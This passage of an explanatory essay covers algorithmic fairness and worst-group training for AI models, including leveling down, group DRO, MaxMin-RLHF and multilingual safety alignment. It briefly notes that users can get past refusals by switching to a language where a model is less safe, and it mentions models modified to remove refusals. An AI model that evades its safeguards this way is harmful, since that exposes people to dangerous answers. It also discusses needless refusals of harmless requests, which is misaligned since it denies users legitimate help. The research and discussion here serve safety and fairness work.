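
Their example is an imaginary program that predicts who will develop lung cancer. It misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white ones, perhaps because its developers trained it mostly on white patients' records. A missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan, so the developers change some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", starting with borderline cases. This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, and eventually the developers decide they can't justify any more of them. If the program still misses more cancers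 in Black patients, the developers can close the rest of the gap only by changing some white patients from high risk to low risk.

Some invented figures show how maximizing accuracy leads to this last step. Suppose each group includes 100 people who will develop cancer, and the program identifies 80 of them among white patients and 60 among Black patients. The developers can change the label of three sets of patients, each containing ten future cancers:

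- 25 Black patients whom the program labels low risk. Changing them to high risk catches ten cancers and causes 15 false alarms, so the program makes five more errors overall.
- 50 other Black patients, whom the program more confidently labels low risk. Changing them catches ten cancers and causes 40 false alarms, or 30 more errors.
- 16 white patients whom the program labels high risk. Changing them to low risk misses ten cancers and spares six healthy people a scan, or four more errors.

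| | Cancers caught, white patients | Cancers caught, Black patients | Cancers missed in total | Added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 80 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Change the first set | 80 | 70 | 50 | 5 |
| Change the first and second sets | 80 | 80 | 40 | 35 |
| Change the first and third sets | 70 | 70 | 60 | 9 |

The last two programs both satisfy equal opportunity. A developer who wants the most accurate fair program will choose the final one because it makes far fewer errors, even though it misses as many cancers as the original. Changing only the first set would have caught the same number of cancers in Black patients and ten more in white patients.

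The developers lose little accuracy by changing the labels of uncertain cases, because those labels were quite likely to be wrong. Raising the worse-off group all the way to the other group's level means changing labels with higher confidence scores, which loses more accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that, if a program's confidence scores are reliable for every group, helping one group and harming the other in this way loses the least accuracy.

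The problem arises partly because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed cancer counted as more than four false alarms, the third program in the table would be the best of the four even without a fairness requirement. A developer who began by asking how much harm each error does might therefore never have to decide whether to level down.

### Tests on real programs

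Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern in two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, by running sample code from their guides. In three separate runs, they used Fairlearn to train programs on the Adult census records, requiring men and women to have equal rates of positive decisions in the first, equal true positive rates (also called recall) in the second and equal true negative rates in the third. They made the programs complex enough to treat men and women differently. Each time, the rate rose for the worse-off group and fell for the better-off group, which was men in the first two runs and women in the third.

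One of IBM's methods, which weights some training examples more than others, had the same effect. Some of the other IBM samples did not make the program fairer even on its training data.

Reports usually give only the gap between the groups, so a reader can't tell which group lost. These runs also don't show whether the losses were necessary. In the researchers' later experiment with minimum rates, women's rate rose without any fall in men's, which suggests that some of the losses were avoidable.

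Zietlow and colleagues tested a range of published fairness methods on programs that label photographs, for example by detecting whether someone is wearing glasses. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and compared results for photos labeled male with results for the rest. The methods lowered accuracy for both groups, and all but one lowered recall. The gap between the groups narrowed because the better-served group lost more.

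The researchers trace this to how such programs learn. A large image program can label nearly all of its training photos correctly, which leaves almost no gap between groups in the training data for a fairness method to correct. The gap appears on new photos, because what the program has learned carries over less well to one group. A method that uses only the training photos can't fix that directly, but it can still narrow the gap by making the program worse in general. A language model that handles every safety example in its training data correctly could have a similar gap, so a developer has to test it on new requests to find out.

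Zietlow and colleagues also tried a remedy. During training, they repeatedly used photos they had set aside to check which group the program served worst, then generated artificial portraits of people in that group. The table gives averages over 32 labeling tasks, in percent. The test with four groups also divided people by whether they had the feature being labeled.

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for worst group | Equal opportunity gap |
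|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, original program | 89.4 | 85.7 | 23.2 |
| Two groups, with new portraits | 89.6 | 85.9 | 25.0 |
| Four groups, original program | 87.4 | 61.7 | 22.0 |
| Four groups, with new portraits | 85.8 | 68.1 | 12.3 |

With two groups, the remedy slightly improved both overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst group but widened the gap, so a developer who judged programs by the gap would have rejected it. With four groups, the worst group gained more than six points while overall accuracy fell by less than two. The two tests used different numbers of training photos, 10,000 and 160,000. In the main comparison, the remedy raised accuracy but lowered recall.

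These experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and none involved a chatbot. Zietlow and colleagues concluded that developers should judge a program by its error rate for the worst-served group and collect more data for that group, and both lessons apply more widely.

### Is unequal accuracy unfair in itself?

It seems unfair for a program to make more mistakes about one group than another. But Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, argues that no kind of parity explains what is wrong with this. The examples concern a hospital program that tells malignant tumors from benign ones, where either kind of mistake hurts the patient:

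- Equal rates of diagnosis: half of the tumors in majority patients are malignant, but only a fifth of those in minority patients. A perfect program would find this difference, and the hospital could equalize the rates only by misdiagnosing people.
- Equal accuracy: the program is right about 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can raise the lower figure. The hospital could achieve equality only by misdiagnosing more majority patients.
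- Equal balance of errors: the program gives majority patients more false alarms and misses more tumors in minority patients. A missed tumor kills a majority patient but not a minority patient. The hospital could move towards equality by replacing some of the majority's false alarms with missed tumors, which would kill people and help nobody.

Thomsen proposes looking at harm instead. If the hospital could improve the program for minority patients at no cost to others, their extra misdiagnoses are a harm it could have prevented. If nobody could improve it, and every alternative would be worse, the program's lower accuracy doesn't harm them. The case is harder when the program could serve the minority better only by serving the majority worse, because changing it may just move the harm to the majority. Thomsen answers that some people and groups are more vulnerable than others, so who suffers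 an error can affect how much harm it does.

The choice between option 1 (95 for group A and 60 for group B) and option 2 (93 and 76) is a hard case of this kind. On a harm-based view, the better option depends on how much more harm a failure does in B than in A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar proposal from Lazar and Stone. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably compromising its accuracy for others.

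Egalitarians can defend parity by taking a deontic view, on which unequal accuracy gives minority patients a claim to a better program, but not a claim to have the program made worse for the majority.

On this view, a gap between groups is a reason for complaint but not a good number to minimize, because it shrinks just as much when the hospital harms one group as when it helps the other. Egalitarians may not have to choose between this deontic view and the telic one, since O'Neill argues that the most plausible kinds of egalitarianism don't fit neatly into either category. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept parity metrics as a warning that a program may be harming some group, but not as a way to decide which program to use.

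Thomsen adds that parity fits egalitarianism poorly. Egalitarians care about how well people's whole lives go, so they have more reason to object when a disadvantaged group loses than when a privileged one does. A parity metric treats the two losses alike. In the MultiJail tests, for example, xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers more often in English than in Bengali. xAI could have closed that gap by making the models less safe for Bengali speakers.

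The philosopher Sune Holm has tried to base some parity requirements on John Broome's principle of fairness. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that in this context the principle requires that individuals have equal chances of a good such as an accurate prediction. Equal rates across groups don't ensure equal chances for individuals.

### Turning other views into metrics

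Parity is only one of the patterns that a metric can use. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann and colleagues ask a developer to make four choices: what each outcome is worth to the people affected, which groups to compare, which people have a claim to the benefit, and what pattern its distribution should follow. Write *U* for the average benefit to the people in a group who have a claim. For two groups, the patterns are:

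| View | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Egalitarianism | $U_a = U_b$ |
| Maximin | Make $U_{\text{worse-off}}$ as high as possible |
| Prioritarianism | Make $k \cdot U_{\text{worse-off}} + U_{\text{better-off}}$ as high as possible, with $k > 1$ |
| Sufficientarianism | $U_a \geq t$ and $U_b \geq t$ |

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all use the first pattern. Using the other patterns would mean judging a program by how well it serves people, though each requires further assumptions. The prioritarian formula, for example, ignores group size, so it can rank option 3 (84 and 78) above option 2 with a much smaller weight on B than a formula that counts every user would need.

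The choice of who has a claim matters just as much. Equal opportunity counts only cases where *Y* = 1, which for refusals means harmful requests. A developer who uses this metric therefore ignores everyone whose harmless request the model refuses. Not everyone who sends a harmful request benefits from a refusal, either. Someone asking for a dangerous dose may well be better off without an answer, but someone who asks in another language how to build a weapon has no claim to be refused as reliably as someone who asks in English.

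Baumann and colleagues use the example of a new cancer drug to show what can go wrong. The drug cures everyone who takes it, but some patients suffer bad side effects. Compared with being cured without side effects, a patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 healthy years from a year of untreated cancer and 0.8 from treatment with side effects. Treatment is therefore worth the risk only for patients who are more likely than not to avoid side effects, and fewer minority patients meet that condition.

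Demographic parity would require the hospital to treat more minority patients, fewer majority patients, or both. A minority patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects can expect to lose 0.56 healthy years with the drug and 0.4 without it. A majority patient with a 70% chance can expect to lose 0.24 with it and 0.4 without it. Treating the first patient and turning away the second would bring the treatment rates closer together but leave each patient worse off by 0.16 healthy years on average.

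*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) argues that equal opportunity is the right test only for benefits that people should receive because they deserve them, not when the aim is equality, meeting basic needs or helping the worse-off. It recommends separating the prediction from the decision that follows it. For a chatbot, the prediction is how likely a request is to be harmful, and the decision is whether to answer.

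Suppose answering a harmful request does nine times as much harm as answering a harmless one does good. The model should then answer only if the chance that the request is harmful is below 10%. If an answer is worth twice as much to group B because its members have no other help, the cutoff for B rises to about 18%. The model would then refuse B's requests less often, even though it weighs harm and benefit the same way for everyone. But if a bad answer also does twice as much harm in B, because nobody is there to correct it, the cutoff returns to 10%.

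Three researchers who worked on the four-part framework later questioned what group metrics can show about justice. Hertweck and colleagues argue that theories of justice mostly concern individuals, while group metrics measure only whether departures from a just distribution fall more heavily on some groups. They imagine a bank clerk who tosses a coin for each loan application. Two groups of applicants would get loans at the same rate, regardless of who could repay. Similarly, if only 1% of each group had enough of some vital good, the groups would be equal but almost everyone would still have too little. Hertweck and colleagues would therefore test both how close people are to a just distribution and whether one group bears more of the shortfall.

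### What safety metrics reward

The common measures of safety across languages contain similar assumptions, usually without anyone stating them.

| Measure | Closest view | Can the score improve when no language becomes safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe response rate | Utilitarianism, if every unsafe answer does equal harm | No |
| Unsafe response rate in the worst language | Maximin | No |
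| Gap between English and other languages | Egalitarianism | Yes |
| Consistency across languages | Egalitarianism, applied to each request | Yes |

Measuring the gap to English also makes English the standard for every other language. Anthropic's table of knowledge scores, for example, gives each language's score as a percentage of the same model's English score. If a new model did worse in English and the same in every other language, every other language's percentage would rise. This wouldn't mislead a reader who also sees the English score, but it would be a problem if a developer used the percentages as a target.

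Consistency is harder to interpret, but it matters because users can sometimes get around a safeguard by changing language. For *IndicSafe*, the study of South Asian languages, native speakers translated 500 English prompts into 12 languages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled ten models' answers to the resulting 6,000 prompts as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A question about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes led to unsafe answers in Hindi but safe or ambiguous ones in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

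More than 45% of the harmful prompts received inconsistent labels across languages. Counting all prompts, a model's answers received the same label in every language only 12.8% of the time. The first figure must come from a looser test of consistency. Harmful prompts made up about two thirds of the set, so if nearly 55% of them had received the same label in every language, the overall figure would have been at least about 36%.

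Neither figure measures danger directly. If a model refuses a harmful request in Tamil and gives a safe, factual reply in Urdu, the two answers get different labels even though both are acceptable. Labeling errors also add up quickly over 12 languages. If each answer independently had a 90% chance of getting its usual label, all 12 would match only 28% of the time. The grader, GPT-4o, had an agreement score with human annotators of about 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the inconsistency probably comes from the grading.

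Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also measure consistency with entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. If *p* is the share of languages in which a model's answer to a prompt gets label *k*, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The result is 0 when every language gets the same label and 2 when the four labels are equally common. The researchers treat a lower average as better. But a model that answers a request unsafely in all 12 languages scores 0, the best possible score. If its developer makes the answer safe in six of them, the score worsens to 1, although six groups of speakers are better protected and none is worse off.

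The published results include a real case of uniform failure. One measure is how much a model's share of safe answers varies across languages. Of the ten models, Qwen 1.5, a small and now old model from Alibaba, varied least.

| Model | Safe answers (%) | Unsafe answers (%) | Variation in safe answers between languages (points) | Consistency across languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 84.8 |
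| Command A | 59.2 | 12.9 | 14.0 | 63.7 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4.6 | 49.5 | **4.0** | 63.8 |

Qwen 1.5 varied so little because its answers were hardly ever safe in any language. On the last measure, it was as consistent as Cohere's Command A, which gave safe answers 13 times as often. Grok-3 was both the safest of the ten models and the most consistent on that measure, since a model that nearly always answers safely has little room to vary. High consistency can therefore mean that a model is reliably good or reliably bad, and readers need the safety scores to tell which.

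A developer worried about users switching languages could instead measure the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely in all 12 languages. Making an answer safer can never lower this share, and a model that fails in every language scores zero. The share doesn't rise when a request is fixed in only some of the languages where it fails, so the developer would still need the safety rate for each language. To catch needless refusals, the developer should also measure the share of harmless requests that the model answers usefully in every language.

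## Training a model for its worst-served group

Developers can apply an aggregation rule during training, as well as when choosing between finished models. Ordinary training optimizes average performance. Methods that optimize the worst group's performance instead have often improved it with only a small drop in the average, and sometimes with none. These methods can fail badly when one group's task is harder than the others', which is likely for languages the model handles poorly.

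### From the average loss to the worst group's loss

During training, a program scores how wrong the model is on each example. This score is the loss, and training changes the model's internal settings, θ (theta), to make the average loss smaller. If group *g* supplies a share *s* of the examples and has an average loss *L*, ordinary training aims at

$$\min_\theta \sum_g s_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

Each group's weight is its share of the training data, so a language with 1% of the examples gets 1% of the weight, however many users speak it.

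Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average with the highest group loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical way to do this. The program keeps a weight *q* for each group and alternates between two steps. It first raises the weights of groups with high losses, then adjusts the model using the weighted losses. With a step size η (eta), the new weights are

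$$q_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Suppose a strong language has a loss of 5 and a weak one a loss of 40, both start with a weight of 0.5, and η is 0.02. The strong language's weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.553 and the weak one's 0.5 × e^0.8 = 1.113. Dividing both by their sum gives about 0.33 and 0.67, so the next adjustment counts the weak language twice as much as the strong one. If training then brings the losses to 8 and 20, the following update gives 0.28 and 0.72. The weak language's weight keeps rising as long as its loss is higher.

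Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, a program had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but only 56 of the 4,795 training photos showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary programs learned to judge by the background and did badly on those birds. The other tasks were recognizing blond hair in photos where blond men were rare, and judging whether one sentence contradicts another. The table gives accuracy on new examples, in percent.

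| | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| Hair color | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| Sentences | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

The worst group gained 11 to 41 points, and the average fell by 1.4 to 3.5. But the gains depended on stopping the program from memorizing its training examples, for instance by ending training early. Without such limits, the worst group in the hair-color task scored 41.1% with or without group DRO. When a program gets every training example right, no group in the training data is doing worse than the others, so group DRO has nothing to improve. Zietlow and colleagues later encountered the same problem with fairness methods.

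A simpler approach is to show the program examples from every group equally often. This worked almost as well as group DRO on the two photo tasks. On the sentence task, the worst group's accuracy was 64.8%, slightly lower than with ordinary training, apparently because the program gave too much weight to the rarest group and too little to the others.

### A reward model for each group

Chatbots learn much of their behavior from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot trains to earn high rewards. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) argued that one reward model cannot represent groups who want different things, because it learns from their pooled choices. Suppose 90% of the comparisons come from a group that prefers the cautious answer 20% of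 the time, and 10% come from a group that prefers it 90% of the time. The pooled rate is 27%, so the reward model learns to score the less cautious answer higher for both groups.

Their "impossibility result" puts a lower limit on what this costs a group. If η is now the group's share of the feedback, ε (epsilon) measures how far its preferences differ from everyone else's, and *c* depends on the model and the training settings, then

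$$\text{Gap} \geq c\,\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)$$

The gap is the difference between the reward the group gets and the reward it would get from a model trained for that group alone. It grows as the group becomes smaller or more unusual. "Impossibility" is a strong word for this gap. When groups want incompatible answers, any single model must fall short of that standard for at least one group, and this includes a model trained by the method Chakraborty and colleagues propose.

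Their method learns a separate reward model for each group. If nobody has labeled the groups, the program assigns each person to whichever reward model best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats. It then trains the chatbot, π, on the reward *r* of whichever group currently has the lowest:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u] - \beta\,D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term is a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot.

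In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated users with contrasting preferences. With ten majority users for each minority user, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows the percentage of the time GPT-4 chose the trained chatbot over the original for three pairs of groups, with the majority group first in each pair.

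| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

The first row is the fairer comparison for MaxMin-RLHF, because MaxMin-RLHF's reward models learned from groups of equal size. MaxMin-RLHF does far better than the second row and between one and eight points better than the first, on only 50 test prompts. No group did worse, so the experiment doesn't show what the majority might have to give up.

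### Doing without a reward model

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to direct preference optimization, a simpler kind of preference training. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The paper's method calculates the loss for each group and updates the group weights much as in the worked example, with a correction so that groups with little data don't fall behind.

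They also tell the model which group it is answering. The model can then give each group a different answer, so the groups compete only for training effort. MaxMin-RLHF instead uses one way of answering for everybody, so a change that helps one group can directly hurt another.

The researchers trained Google's small Gemma-2B model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan to predict the most popular option in each country. Their method lowered the worst country's loss, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the spread between countries. It gave more weight to two countries where the model had done badly from the start. If the numbering in the results follows the list of countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, which would mean that the worst-served group isn't necessarily the one with the least data.

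Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and tasks of similar difficulty. They also warn that it can lower average performance, and suggest a compromise. With fixed weights μ (mu) and a parameter χ (chi) between 0 and 1, the loss becomes

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

With two groups, equal fixed weights and χ set to one half, the worse-off group can get at most 75% of the weight. The paper leaves open how to choose χ.

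### What later work has changed

MaxMin-RLHF worked poorly for the groups that most need it. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the feedback before it did about as well as the majority. A reward model trained on very few comparisons is unreliable, so maximizing its reward doesn't help the people it is supposed to represent.

Their alternative learns shared features from everyone's feedback and uses each group's own feedback only to decide how much each feature matters to that group. When the minority supplied 1% of the feedback on a film-review writing task, its average score rose from 0.59 to 0.69, while a model trained on the minority's true preferences scored 0.81. On math problems, the new method did better when the minority supplied up to 10% of the feedback and worse at 15% and 20%. Sharing features seems to help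 groups that have little data of their own but hinder those that have enough.

Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, found that the worst-off group changed an average of 20 to 41 times per 1,000 training steps, depending on the kind of training. Their method trains next on the data source with the highest recent loss, after adding a bonus for sources it hasn't checked lately, whose loss estimates may be out of date. The table compares this method's accuracy, in percent, with that of drawing on all sources equally.

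| Task and model | Lowest score, equal sampling | Lowest score, new method | Average, equal sampling | Average, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math and instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 28.5 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| Math and instructions, Llama3.1-8B | 22.1 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| Preferences, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Preferences, Llama3.2-3B | 73.8 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
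| Common sense, GLM4-9B | 77.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 87.7 |

The lowest score rose in every case, while the average rose in three and fell in three, by at most 1.5 points. So protecting the worst group doesn't always hurt the others, perhaps because the model has the most left to learn about a neglected group. These groups are kinds of task, though, not kinds of user, and none of the tests measured safety.

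### Between the average and the minimum

A developer doesn't have to choose between the average and the minimum. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, describes a family of rules, the power means, that runs continuously from one to the other. For groups with scores *x* and weights *w* that add up to 1,

$$M_p = \Big(\sum_g w_g\,x_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

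At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and as *p* approaches minus infinity the result approaches the minimum. (At *p* = 0 the formula breaks down, and the geometric mean takes its place.) For the four versions of the invented model, weighted by users, the results are:

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −10 | *p* = −40 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 (95 and 60) | **91.5** | 90.7 | 74.9 | 63.6 | 60 |
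| Option 2 (93 and 76) | 91.3 | **91.1** | **88.4** | 80.5 | 76 |
| Option 3 (84 and 78) | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.1 | **81.8** | **78** |
| Option 4 (60 and 60) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Power means with *p* below 1 are prioritarian rules. They rank options the same way as Atkinson's curves with γ = 1 − *p*, so the square root corresponds to *p* = ½. Training for the strict minimum gives the worst-off far more priority than most prioritarians would defend.

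*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) uses power means in RLHF and shows that MaxMin-RLHF is the extreme case. Its method breaks the problem into a series of ordinary weighted averages. Once a developer has a model for each separate aim, such as safety or helpfulness, it can combine them for a new value of *p* with almost no further training. This makes it practical to compare several degrees of priority before choosing one. *APPA* (2026) instead adjusts how it combines groups' rewards during training.

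Cousins also explains why protecting against uncertainty and caring about the worst-off lead to the same mathematics. In a game based on Rawls's veil of ignorance, one player designs a world and an opponent then decides whose place the designer will take. If the opponent can choose anyone, the designer has to make the worst-off person's position as good as possible. A milder rule applies when the opponent can only change the odds of landing in each place, within limits.

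For most safety failures, a developer knows roughly who its users are, so it needs a moral argument like Rawls's to justify training only for the worst-served group. But an attacker who wants help with a weapon can choose any language, including the one in which the model is least safe, so training for the worst group fits that case well.

### When a group cannot catch up

Group DRO compares losses as if every group could reach the same minimum. Suppose the weak language's loss cannot fall below 35, because the available text is ambiguous or full of errors, while the strong language's loss stays at 5. If both languages start with equal weight, the weak language has more than 99% of the weight after eight updates. Further training then barely improves performance on the weak language, and performance on the strong language could get worse without affecting the objective until its loss reached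 35.

Wrong labels have the same effect. Suppose annotators mark the wrong answer as better in 30% of one group's comparisons and 5% of another's. Under the standard loss for such comparisons, even a perfect model of people's real preferences would have a loss of about 0.61 for the first group and 0.20 for the second. The first group would look three times worse served, though only the labels differ. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a model trained for the worst-served group then either learns the mistakes or never equalizes the losses. For safety, learning the mistakes could mean giving dangerous answers that a careless annotator approved. The risk is probably greatest in languages the model handles poorly, where developers have few native speakers to check the labels.

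For small groups, models also tend to do worse on new examples than on training ones. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* examples. On the bird photos, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they set *C* too high, the small groups did better and the large ones did worse.

One safeguard is to cap the extra weight a group can get, as *STaR-DRO* (2026) does for groups that stay difficult throughout training. If no group's weight could exceed four times another's, the strong language in the example would always keep at least 20% of the weight. A cap limits the damage, but developers still can't tell from it whether a high loss comes from neglect or from a hard task.

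MaxMin-RLHF also has a problem comparing rewards between groups. Reward models learn only which of two answers people prefer, so adding 10 to every reward for one group changes none of the predictions, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. Xiong and Singh avoid this by assuming that every reward has the same average for a reference model, which is a convention rather than a fact about anyone's well-being. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their version of the problem, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences are spread most evenly over the possible answers. A group could therefore count as worst off because its members care little which answer they get.

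### Who draws the groups

Suppose 80% of a language's speakers use the standard dialect, where the model scores 90, and 20% use a nonstandard dialect, where it scores 50. The model's average for the language is 82, so another language where it scores 80 counts as the worst served and gets the extra training. If the developer lists the dialects separately, the extra training goes to the nonstandard dialect. *APPA* reports both an average and a minimum, but the minimum is also taken over group averages, so it would miss these speakers too.

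Software can define the groups instead. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to divide the training data into the two groups with the largest difference in performance, then trains the chatbot to do well while keeping that difference small. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts problems by how often the model currently solves them. Concentrating on the persistently hard ones improved results by up to 13% over the standard method.

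Such groups can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. But a group of "difficult examples" may mix neglected dialects with badly worded questions, and it has no members who could claim better treatment. Zheng and colleagues also penalize any difference in performance, which could reward leveling down, although the rest of their objective discourages it.

### Comparing each group with its own best

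A more direct answer to unequal difficulty is to measure how far each group falls short of the best result it could have. If *L*\* is the lowest loss a model could reach for group *g*, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_g \big(L_g(\theta) - L_g^*\big)$$

Suppose the best possible losses in the worked example are 3 for the strong language and 35 for the weak one. The strong language is then 2 above its best and the weak one is 5 above. One update gives them weights of about 0.49 and 0.51, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 under the original method.

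The best possible loss is hard to know, so AutoMixAlign, a 2025 method that Zang and colleagues tested against their own, estimates it by training a specialist model for each source of data. On the preference task, one version of AutoMixAlign raised the lowest score from 76.8% to 80.3% with one model and from 73.8% to 77.4% with the other. Zang and colleagues' method did about as well without training specialists, so the correction made little difference on this task.

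Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, apply the same idea to preferences, including for groups that overlap. They used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped by age, gender, expertise and other traits. For each group, they divided the average rating of the best single way of serving everyone in it by the average rating of what its members got, so 1 matches that standard and higher is worse. A method that served everybody alike scored 1.28 for its worst-off group, compared with 1.12 for choosing coffees at random and 1.08 for a method that took account of people's groups. Serving everybody alike gave a higher overall average than choosing at random but left several groups worse off.

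A model can meet even this standard while serving part of a group badly. If half of a group likes only one answer and the other half likes only another, no single answer can please more than half of them. A model that always gives the first answer therefore gets a perfect ratio of 1, even though half the group never gets an answer it likes.

The moral drawback is that a group with poor prospects can count as well served. Suppose a strong language scores 95 and could reach 98, while a weak one scores 60 and could reach only 62 with the data available. The strong language gets the extra training because it is 3 points below its best and the weak one is only 2 points below, although the model fails speakers of the weak language in 40% of their exchanges. Thomsen's view of harm partly supports this choice, since on that view a failure that nobody could prevent doesn't wrong anyone. A prioritarian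 would object that those speakers' claims depend on how badly off they are, not on how close the model is to its limit.

The limit of 62 also depends on the text and annotators the developer has paid for so far, so treating it as fixed would excuse past neglect. A developer could reasonably use each group's shortfall to divide up training on the data it already has. But it should use the 60, rather than the shortfall, to decide which data to collect next and whether the model is safe enough to release in a language.

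## What safer weak languages cost strong-language users

Safety training can often help speakers of weak languages without making strong-language users worse off. In experiments from 2026, several new methods made models safer in both weak languages and English. Some simpler methods made models less safe in English, in one case by 12 percentage points. When safety training damaged a model's general ability, speakers of weak languages usually lost more than English speakers. But the studies provide little evidence about over-refusal, the side effect that English speakers would be most likely to notice.

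### How the methods work

Most of the methods start with a model that already behaves fairly safely in English and extend that behavior to other languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the same model. The student copy gets a harmful request in Bengali, for example. The teacher copy gets the request in both Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed. This requires translated requests but no ready-made answers.

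Some tokens matter more than others, because a few words decide whether an answer becomes a refusal. The method therefore gives each token a weight, which it then rescales over the whole answer:

$$w_t = \Big(1 - \frac{H_t}{\log K}\Big)(1 - p_t)$$

*H* measures how evenly the teacher spreads its probability across its *K* most likely next tokens, and *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's most likely token. If the teacher puts all its probability on one token, the weight is 0.9 when the student gives that token a probability of 10%, and 0.05 when the student gives it 95%.

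Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, do without training. They look for "safety neurons", units inside the model that respond much more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. Then they calculate a change Δ*W* to the weights feeding those neurons, so that a harmful request in a weak language produces the same response as it would in English. The best change minimizes

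$$\lVert X_h\,\Delta W - D \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_s\,\Delta W \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

Here *X*ₕ is the model's representation of harmful requests in the weak language, and *D* is the difference between the English response and the current one. The first term is small when the edit closes that difference. The second term penalizes any effect on harmless requests, represented by *X*ₛ, and the third keeps the edit small.

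Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, trace how such neurons connect from one layer to the next and call the connected sets safety pathways. They found that English shares a small part of its pathways with other languages. When they blocked the shared part in Qwen3-8B, the unsafe response rate outside English rose from 33% to 92% on one test. Blocking the same number of random connections changed almost nothing. They then trained only the weights on the English pathways, less than 1% of the model, using refusals in English and their translations.

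In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) combine two copies of a model, one trained on about 2,000 English safety examples and the other on at least 70,000 ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. For each layer, they compare the share of each copy's total change that occurred there. They take the layer from the copy with the clearly larger share, or average the two layers if the shares are about equal. This produces a separate model for each language.

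*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tests whether safety training in English is enough. The researchers took versions of Llama 3.1 that other people had modified to remove the ability to refuse. They retrained these with direct preference optimization on pairs of answers, one a refusal and the other harmful. One training set had 2,889 pairs in English, and another had the same number in each of 12 European languages.

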